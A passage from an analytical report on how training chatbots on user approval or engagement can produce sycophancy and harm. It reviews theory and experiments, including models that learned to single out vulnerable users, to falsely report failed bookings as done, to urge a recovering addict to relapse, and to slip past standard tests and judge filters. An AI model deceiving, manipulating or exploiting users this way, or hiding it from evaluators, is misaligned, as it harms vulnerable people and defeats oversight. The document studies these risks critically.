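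The ranking fits poorly with a simple version of the proxy reading, in which the apps known to select for engagement would pressure users to stay most often. Chai, the only one of the six whose engagement training is described in detail, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Its methods may have changed between 2023 and 2025, and the other companies may have optimised harder without publishing anything, but the table still doesn't support that version. Role-play could also explain at least some of the replies. Characters who seize a departing lover's arm are common in romantic fiction, and on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers were talking to popular characters that came with their own descriptions.

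De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of such replies on a chatbot of their own. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and were randomly given either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After the polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. In the most effective one, the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, and people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's claimed increase of up to 14 times evidently refers to messages, since time rose about sixfold.

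People's questionnaire answers linked the extra messages to anger under all five tactics and to curiosity only after the remark about one more thing, not to enjoyment. Of 250 people who replied to a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, often politely. A reward model like Chai's simplest one would have scored those replies as successes because the user answered. Training on engagement could therefore teach a chatbot to use these tactics, although the experiment involved no training and can't show that any company's chatbot learned them this way.

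The effect is also small, since an extra minute and a half is little compared with the hours a day described in the lawsuits. In two of the datasets that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only about one conversation in nine contained a goodbye. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. A company that trained its chatbot to lengthen sessions would probably encourage these replies, while one that trained it to bring users back a month later might eliminate them.

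## Why training on approval can harm a small group of users

Longer sessions and return visits don't show that users are better off, and theorists have worked out in some detail when optimising such measures does harm. Their models show how a company could train on approval in good faith and see its average rating rise while badly hurting a few of its customers, though they can't show what happened to any particular user.

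Let x be a user and everything they have told the chatbot, and let y be a reply. W(x, y) is the reply's effect on the user's welfare, and A(x, y) is the chance that the user approves of the reply. A policy gives the probability of each reply to each x. The developer wants the policy with the highest average W but can only measure A, so training searches for the policy with the highest average A.

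Training for the highest average approval can harm a few users even though the average covers everyone, because a policy can answer different people differently. It scores highest by giving each user the reply that user is most likely to approve of. If one person in a million most approves of a reply that will ruin them, the best-scoring policy gives them that reply. The rarity of such people affects how easily training finds the reply, but not which policy scores best.

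### When a higher score means lower welfare

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several attributes and a machine whose reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

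Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the platform starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, so that welfare is 17.6. The designers then reward only revenue and engagement quality. If the system raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, welfare first climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Anyone who checked while welfare was still rising would have concluded that the measure worked.

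In this example the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that welfare falls below any given level under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad, which is typically true when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute that the reward leaves out must be able to fall very low. The proof assumes that the machine pursues a fixed reward to its limit.

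Chatbot training only partly fits these assumptions. An approval score probably leaves out most of what matters to a user in crisis, and that user's welfare can fall very far. But developers eventually stop training, usually penalise drift from the original model, and change the reward between versions. In the theorem's mathematical model, someone who keeps updating the reward can steadily improve outcomes if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't hinder the updates. So the theorem applies best to a proxy that nobody corrects, and an argument for catastrophe also needs premises about why nobody could correct it.

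### An example with 2% of users

Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if a chatbot can use harmful means to win positive feedback from them. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a company compares three policies. The approval rates are invented.

| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 40% | 69.4% |
| Validates everyone | 65% | 90% | 65.5% |
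| Validates only gameable users | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Validating everyone earns less approval than honesty, because ordinary users like it a little less and far outnumber the gameable ones. It would earn more only if more than about 9% of users were gameable. Validating only the gameable users earns more approval than either, and ordinary users notice no change. Average approval rises by one percentage point, which an A/B test with about 33,000 people on each version would usually detect, so the company would have good reason to ship the new version.

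Average approval also hides how much damage the targeted policy does. Suppose an honest reply gives any user one unit of welfare, while validation takes 50 units from a gameable user. Average welfare is then 1 under the honest policy and slightly below zero under the targeted one. Approval has gone up and the average benefit has disappeared, though 98% of users are exactly as well off as before.

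A chatbot doesn't have to identify gameable users accurately to score higher by targeting them. If it validated every gameable user and also, by mistake, a fifth of the ordinary ones, it would still score slightly higher than an honest chatbot. It might therefore be able to rely on a crude cue, such as a user saying that nobody else understands them. Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in training experiments where only 2% of the simulated users were gameable.

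The example simplifies by treating gameable users as a fixed group. Some people give good ratings to whatever supports their views, some rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and some can't see what the chatbot actually did. Almost anyone could fit one of these descriptions at a vulnerable moment, so the 2% might be better understood as a share of conversations than of people.

### Whether training finds the flattering reply

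Even if targeting scores best, training might not produce it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when training on a learned reward makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average e^(βr) than the correcting ones. When β is small, this amounts to comparing their average rewards, but when β is large, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if correcting replies score better on average.

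Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and βr is 2 points higher for every agreeing reply than for every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the model then agrees 65% of the time. If the original model had agreed in only 1 of 1,000 replies, the same training would raise the rate to about 0.7%. A model that almost never validates a delusion is therefore still fairly safe after one round of training on approval. But if the company starts each round from the previous round's model, three equally strong rounds would raise the rate from 0.1% to about 29%.

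Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies to choose from. This procedure made sycophancy less common on the other questions.

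A single reward model can make a chatbot more honest on most questions but less honest on a large minority, and a company that tracked only average sycophancy could easily miss the decline. The result is weaker evidence about people in crisis, because the questions came from trivia and similar tests and the researchers had instructed a model to agree with the user or correct them. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

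Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people favour answers that match their own mistakes. Users who click thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts, which paid raters usually aren't. The conjecture is untested, but the Claude data fit it. Users gave a thumbs-up unusually often to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, while Anthropic's preference model did not particularly favour such replies.

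### Changing the person who gives the rating

So far we have assumed that users' tastes are fixed. But a chatbot can also change what users approve of, so a system trained on their approval may score higher by making them easier to please.

Researchers first raised this problem about recommender systems, the software that chooses posts, videos and news stories. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience into one whose clicks are easier to predict. The developers wanted only better predictions, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

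Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. A learner has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its score, but the incentive stays hidden if the training method never connects the behaviour with the later reward. In simple tests, the incentive mostly stayed hidden under ordinary training. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now learned the unwanted behaviour, even though the score and the task were the same. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and further. Rotating learners between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

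The simulated users were built to be changeable, so the experiment can't show how changeable real people are. But its outer loop is close to industry practice. A company that gives real users several versions of a chatbot for a week and keeps the one they use most is also selecting on how users behave after they have had time to change. The company may therefore reward influence over users even if its reinforcement learning scores each reply separately.

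A learner can also find this strategy without an outer loop. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard algorithm that learns from long-run reward learned to make recommendations that shifted simulated users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting such shifts before release and penalising the unwanted ones. In simulations, the penalised recommenders kept preference shifts much closer to those the researchers had defined as safe. This is harder to do with real people, because it requires a model of how they choose and nobody can observe their true preferences directly.

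Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that a system has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. To test for such a goal, they draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through the event, to the reward. The goal is possible only if there is a path, but the diagram alone can't establish that the system has the goal.

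When a chatbot is trained on users' ratings, its reply can affect the user's state of mind, which in turn affects the rating and therefore the reward. This effect is much weaker when a paid rater judges someone else's conversation, because the reply barely affects the rater's own life. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already alter users' emotions to collect more likes, but they treat it as unproven.

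*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further one at +100. The total is positive by the third, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will convert him. Bob is delighted afterwards, so asking him whether he is satisfied won't reveal that the system changed what he wants.

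The same thing could happen to the ordinary users in the 2% example. Suppose ten validating replies turn an ordinary user into a gameable one. Those replies get 65% approval instead of 70%, so the chatbot loses half a thumbs-up in total. Each later reply gets 90% instead of 70%, so the chatbot makes up the loss within three more replies. A company that rewarded whole conversations could then train a chatbot to make users gameable, as well as to find those who already are.

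Optimising over a shorter period would remove this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can create others. Clickbait attracts clicks but later costs the publisher readers' trust, so only a system that ignores the future will favour it. The manipulative farewells of companion apps may be similar, since they lengthened conversations but made people more inclined to quit the app. Carroll and colleagues also prove that if a changed user would give higher ratings than the unchanged user ever could, a system that optimises over a long enough period does better by changing the user. Their proof covers a simplified case in which the user has two possible states of mind and, once changed, cannot return to the first.

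Training only on the user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn the initial preferences of a patient called Charlie and never update them. If Charlie initially approves of his unhealthy thoughts, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, including the first, the latest and those held at each moment. Each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

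Training can also go wrong when it rewards a step toward the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes the best-scoring policy stay at that step forever, because reaching the goal means a long wait before the next reward. Emotional support is arguably such a step. A user who comes back every evening for comfort keeps supplying approval, while one who recovers may stop writing. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot keeps people unwell for this reason, but a score based on approval or visits would not penalise a chatbot that did.

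### How agreement can build a false belief

These models explain why a chatbot might come to agree too much. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, assumes this agreement and examines its effect on an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs in response to evidence exactly as the rules of probability require.

The simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts out 50% confident that they are. In the model, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

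1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most strengthen the opinion that the user just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
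4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

At first the user assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each fact against vaccines is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so she multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. One such fact takes her from 50% to 60%, and a second to 69%. Hearing twelve more facts against vaccines than for them would take her from 50% to past 99%, the level Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

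The simulations covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies. An impartial chatbot almost never produced a spiral. The rate was already significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic. At 100%, half of the simulated users became almost certain of the falsehood, and the other half became equally certain of the truth, also because the chatbot kept agreeing with them. A user who happened to voice a doubt about vaccines received support for it, became more likely to voice it again, and then received more support. This happened even though the chatbot was not designed to promote any view about vaccines or to persuade anyone.

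Chandra and colleagues isolated this loop by simulating a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level. The loop can strengthen the user's belief even when the chatbot's rate of sycophancy stays constant. That fits the *DelusionEval* result that a longer history made newer models' replies more delusional but not measurably more sycophantic.

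#### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduced the number of spirals in the simulations, but even 10% sycophancy still raised the rate significantly. A truthful chatbot can still select facts that support the user's view. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports her view 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports her, which happens 64% of the time. Everything she hears is true, but she weighs each fact as if the chatbot had picked it at random.

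Truthfulness helps in Chandra and colleagues' model partly because the chatbot has only two facts to choose from, a number they picked for convenience. With ten facts, it could find a true one that supports the user's view more than 99% of the time. A real chatbot can search the web, so a rule against false statements may restrain it much less than the simulations suggest.

The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues gave the user a correct understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, but didn't tell her how sycophantic this one was, so she had to work that out along with the truth about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but declined once the share reached 60%, because such blatant agreement is easy to detect. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder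 to handle because some of its replies are informative, so the user is right to learn from it but occasionally learns the wrong thing. Combining the two remedies still left some risk, and warned users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that stuck to true facts than to one that invented them, probably because careful selection is harder to detect.

A user who starts at 50%, updates correctly and considers the right range of sycophancy levels will wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over those levels. This follows from a standard result in probability. The rate of one half applies only to the unwarned user, who updates correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The paper's title is therefore accurate but easy to misread, because a Bayesian who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic is fairly safe in any one conversation. ChatGPT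 has so many users that even a small rate could affect a great many people.

#### Related models and a test

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, the chatbot produces examples that fit the user's current guess, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence. On average across many users, beliefs get no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more confident in their initial guess.

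The experiment tested this on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with the help of a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Among people who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 8.4% when the chatbot chose examples to fit people's guesses and 5.9% when it had no special instructions about examples. The chatbot's ordinary behaviour was thus about as unhelpful as deliberate confirmation, and it increased people's confidence to a similar degree. The study supports the claim that selective evidence can mislead people without any lies, though a five-minute number puzzle is very different from a delusion.

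Neither model explains why only some users come to harm. In Chandra and colleagues' model, unwarned users are identical, and chance determines which of them spiral. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds differences between users. Its model multiplies the chatbot's tendency to echo the user by the user's liking for flattery. When the product is below a threshold, the user's scepticism pulls them back to an open mind. Above the threshold, the open-minded state becomes unstable and the user slides towards one extreme or the other. Any initial leaning affects which extreme is more likely.

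In one version of the model, a user gets stuck when the chatbot's echo multiplied by the user's liking for flattery exceeds 1. If the echo is 0.8, a user whose liking for flattery is 1.2 scores 0.96 and stays sceptical, while a user at 1.3 scores 1.04 and gets stuck. The same chatbot could be harmless to one person and dangerous to another who is only slightly different. Ghosh and colleagues find that strong outside evidence can free someone who is stuck, unless the chatbot chooses the evidence to suit the user, in which case it makes them more stuck. They did not fit the model to data, so the threshold is only a hypothesis about people.

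### What these models leave out about illness

Clinicians partly define a delusion by its resistance to evidence. In Chandra and colleagues' model, good evidence would bring the user back from 99% confidence in a false belief as readily as bad evidence took her there, so she is badly misinformed but nothing is wrong with her mind. The model also leaves out friends who might contradict her, other sources of news, and the sleep loss, drug use and mania often involved in the clinical cases. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they study only belief, and that people in these cases may also spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others.

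The 50% starting point matters even more. It may suit someone who is undecided about vaccines, but few people start out undecided about whether they are a prophet. If the user initially gave the false belief a one-in-a-million chance, she would need a surplus of 46 supporting facts instead of 12. She would also almost never voice the belief, so the chatbot would have almost nothing to validate. Under the model, spirals into outlandish beliefs should therefore be very rare among people who don't already lean towards them. The initial conviction has to come from something else, perhaps an emerging illness or a chatbot that raises the idea itself. This agrees with the Vanderbilt hospital records, in which chatbots seemed to amplify existing symptoms far more often than they caused new ones.

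The model also explains little about suicide or dependence. A despairing teenager may falsely believe, for instance, that his family would be better off without him, and a chatbot could reinforce that belief in the same way. But whether he acts on it also depends on impulse, what information he can get and who is nearby.

Finally, Chandra and colleagues chose the share of sycophantic replies for each simulation. They attribute real chatbots' sycophancy to training on human feedback, but their simulations don't depend on that explanation, so a company could accept every result in the paper and still deny that its training was to blame.

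## Experiments that train language models on user approval or engagement

Researchers can test that kind of denial by training a well-behaved chatbot on user approval and comparing it with the original model. The lawsuits and chat logs lack this comparison. Chai and Meta trained models on the behaviour of real users, but they published results about engagement, not harm. The experiments that measure harm mostly use simulated users.

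### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated four steps.

1. The model talked to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never saw the same one twice.
2. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
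3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An update made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

The update used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits user feedback because it needs only individual replies labelled good or bad. Standard RLHF needs comparisons between replies to the same prompt, which users rarely provide. The researchers trained the model until the ratings levelled off and then examined the highest-rated version, as a company probably would.

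The experiments covered four settings. In the therapy setting, simulated users described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something similar, and gave the chatbot high ratings when it supported the urge. The model gave sensible advice before training but encouraged the urges afterwards. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever, compared it to a temporary loan and said it was proud of her.

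In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book anything, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather.

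Users in the advice setting were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or neglecting their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. In the political setting, the model already agreed with users fairly often, and training led it to agree with the most extreme views too.

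These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, which is surprising because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model writes, and a safety-trained model seldom writes harmful ones. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to move the model towards unacceptable ones. Rare replies seem to have become common over several rounds of training, much as the previous section's arithmetic suggested they could.

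### Finding the gameable users

At first, every simulated user was gameable. This is implausible for therapy, since many people would appreciate a chatbot talking them out of theft. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable users and ordinary users who preferred honest advice. Each user had a short character profile, and the gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

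Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while advising everyone else properly. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share fell to that level. Ordinary training therefore produced the behaviour expected, as in the 2% example, of a policy that maximises approval.

The training method may have contributed to this result. According to the paper, it ranks all the conversations in a round together and keeps the top 6.25% as good examples. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples despite being only 2% of users. The ratings a company collects might have a similar bias, because delighted users are presumably more likely to leave a rating than mildly satisfied ones.

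A profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually strong hint, so the researchers tried weaker ones, this time with half the users gameable. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful. In another test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users.

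A chatbot could therefore learn to treat vulnerable people differently even if the company never recorded who is vulnerable. It could use any detail that correlates with their ratings, including one that nobody at the company would think to check.

### The reasons the model gave

Williams and colleagues also took a model trained in the therapy setting with 10% of users gameable, and had it write out its reasoning before each reply in notes hidden from the user. It had not written such notes during training. In one test case, an exhausted restaurant owner who had given up methamphetamine three days earlier was tempted to take it again to get through his shifts. When his profile described him as relying too heavily on the chatbot, the model wrote in its notes that he needed the drug to keep his job, and mentioned a need to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". It then told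 him to take the drug. When the profile described him as willing to consider other ways of coping, the model noted the danger of relapse and advised him not to take it.

In almost every case, the notes justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Yet when the researchers asked the same model whether recommending substance use was ever excusable, it said no. They call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning), by analogy with people who invent justifications for what they already want to do.

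The notes are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. Language models' written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces their answers. The researchers had also told the model to keep questioning its motives until it reached the deepest one, because its reasoning was otherwise shallow and vague. A model given that instruction will supply a motive whether or not it has one. The notes do show that asking a chatbot to think before it answers is a poor safeguard against this training, since reasoning almost never led the model to reject the advice it had learned to give.

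### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

The trained models did surprisingly well on standard tests. One sycophancy test uses quiz questions to check whether a model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether a model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. A third measures how often a model completes sentences in a toxic way. Scores often matched the original model's even when every user in training was gameable, and the remaining differences disappeared when only 2% were.

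The harmful behaviour carried over to new topics and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings. The tests probably failed to detect this behaviour because they include no users like those the models had learned to exploit, rather than because the models had learned narrow tricks that wouldn't appear elsewhere.

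Ordinary sycophancy tests missed a much worse fault in these experiments than the one in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which an ordinary test might have caught. The fault in the therapy setting was still easy to find by checking the right replies, because another language model could reliably tell which were harmful by reading them.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the problem. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets into every round of training. This improved the models' scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material. A company that checked only those scores would have become more confident in its chatbot, even though the chatbot was still encouraging gamblers to keep gambling.

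They then had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before they could serve as good examples. They tried several versions. In one, the judge followed a written set of principles. In another, it graded harm on a five-point scale. In a third, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best and none was reliable.

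Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that passed. In booking and advice, the judge missed the subtler manipulation, even though the researchers had told it that the user couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it would be deceptive. Filtering did stop the model from falsely confirming failed bookings, which users would eventually have discovered. But the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, and they might never suspect it was doing so.

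These two safeguards were fairly simple and were tested on small models, so their failure doesn't show that better ones would fail. It does make it less plausible that a company could train heavily on users' ratings and fix the resulting problems afterwards. Williams and colleagues advise against optimising for user feedback.

### What simulated users can and can't establish

An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote a rule that gave harmful replies high ratings, then found that training on those ratings made harmful replies more common. They concede that some details are unrealistic, particularly the booking software that always fails and the advice setting in which risky choices turn out well. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does.

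They also argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users rate replies in these ways. This minority could include people who deliberately steer the chatbot towards harm and people who misjudge its replies. The ratings of real Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* support part of this, but that study didn't measure how much more users would have liked a delusional reply than an honest one. The strength of the training pressure depends on that difference.

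Even if a sceptic accepts the rule, it did not guarantee that the model would find the harmful replies, that it would distinguish one user in 50, or that the change would be absent from ordinary tests, so these are the results that should change the sceptic's mind.

Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly giving vulnerable users a chatbot that was learning to harm them, which no ethics board should allow. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. They argue that users should be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the rater but can learn a good deal about the user. That seems right, but persuading someone that faulty code works is very different from encouraging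 a delusion.

The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, whereas many of the alleged harms developed over weeks or months. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not increase harm significantly. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but slow manipulation could also be harder to learn than the theory suggests. The experiment gives little support to the idea that a chatbot learns to change a user's tastes gradually to earn better ratings later.

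Model size is less of a problem. The same harms appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. Commercial chatbots are presumably much larger, though. A stronger model might recognise vulnerable people more accurately, or its safety training might be more robust, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

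A bigger difference from commercial practice is that simulated approval was the only reward in the main experiments. Whether a model starts exploiting users may depend on how much weight approval has relative to other signals, such as safety. Companies don't publish those weights.

### Training to win sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a reward with no built-in bias towards harm. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, each of whom read two versions of a text and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought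 of each version.

Nobody told the simulated audience to reward dishonesty, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the models' texts against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Kind of deception | Texts flagged before | Texts flagged after |
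|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models. The paper reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. For example, Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation was from about 17 posts to 49, out of 1,024. Some of the flagged errors are minor. One post counted as disinformation because it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

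The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the model with that sales gain. The vote gain and the rise in election disinformation also come from two different models. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, so some of the deception might come from further training itself rather than from what the audience liked. A model trained on randomly chosen texts would have helped to settle this.

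The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populism and misrepresentation again rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

In one check, real people saw pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulation had predicted. This supports using simulated audiences to predict what people will choose, but it doesn't test whether real buyers would also have rewarded the false claims.

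*Moloch's Bargain* therefore provides modest evidence that training on approval can increase dishonesty even when nobody designed the approval to reward dishonesty. The effects are much smaller and less consistent than those in the therapy experiment. This is roughly as expected, because a typical audience only weakly prefers misleading texts, while gameable users by definition reward harm. No one in the audience was in distress, and the models wrote single messages rather than holding conversations.

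### Training for warmth

A company might also make its chatbot sycophantic by training it to be nice, even without ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbots' replies from 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The largest was GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the lawsuits against OpenAI.

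The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11 points when a user stated a false belief along with the question. It was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 when the user also said they felt sad, but happiness and anger had no such effect.

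Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models mostly kept their scores on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, and refused harmful requests about as often as before. As in the therapy experiment, ordinary tests would have revealed little of the problem. Using a system prompt to tell two models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

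The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). The journal version has a more careful title, in which warmth training "can" reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

The training examples contained the same information as the originals, so it is not obvious why the models became less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship. A model trained on a great deal of human conversation may have learned that warmth and agreement go together, so that training it to be warmer also makes it agree more. If so, the loss of accuracy came from imitation and did not involve a proxy for approval.

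It still matters for the proxy reading because companies may choose warmth based on what users like. If users prefer the warmer of two versions in an A/B test and the company ships it, the company has used their approval to select a chatbot that agrees more readily with sad people who are wrong, without anyone needing to reward agreement. But a company could also make its chatbot warm because it thinks a good assistant should be kind, and the transcripts would look the same.

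### How much sycophancy comes from feedback

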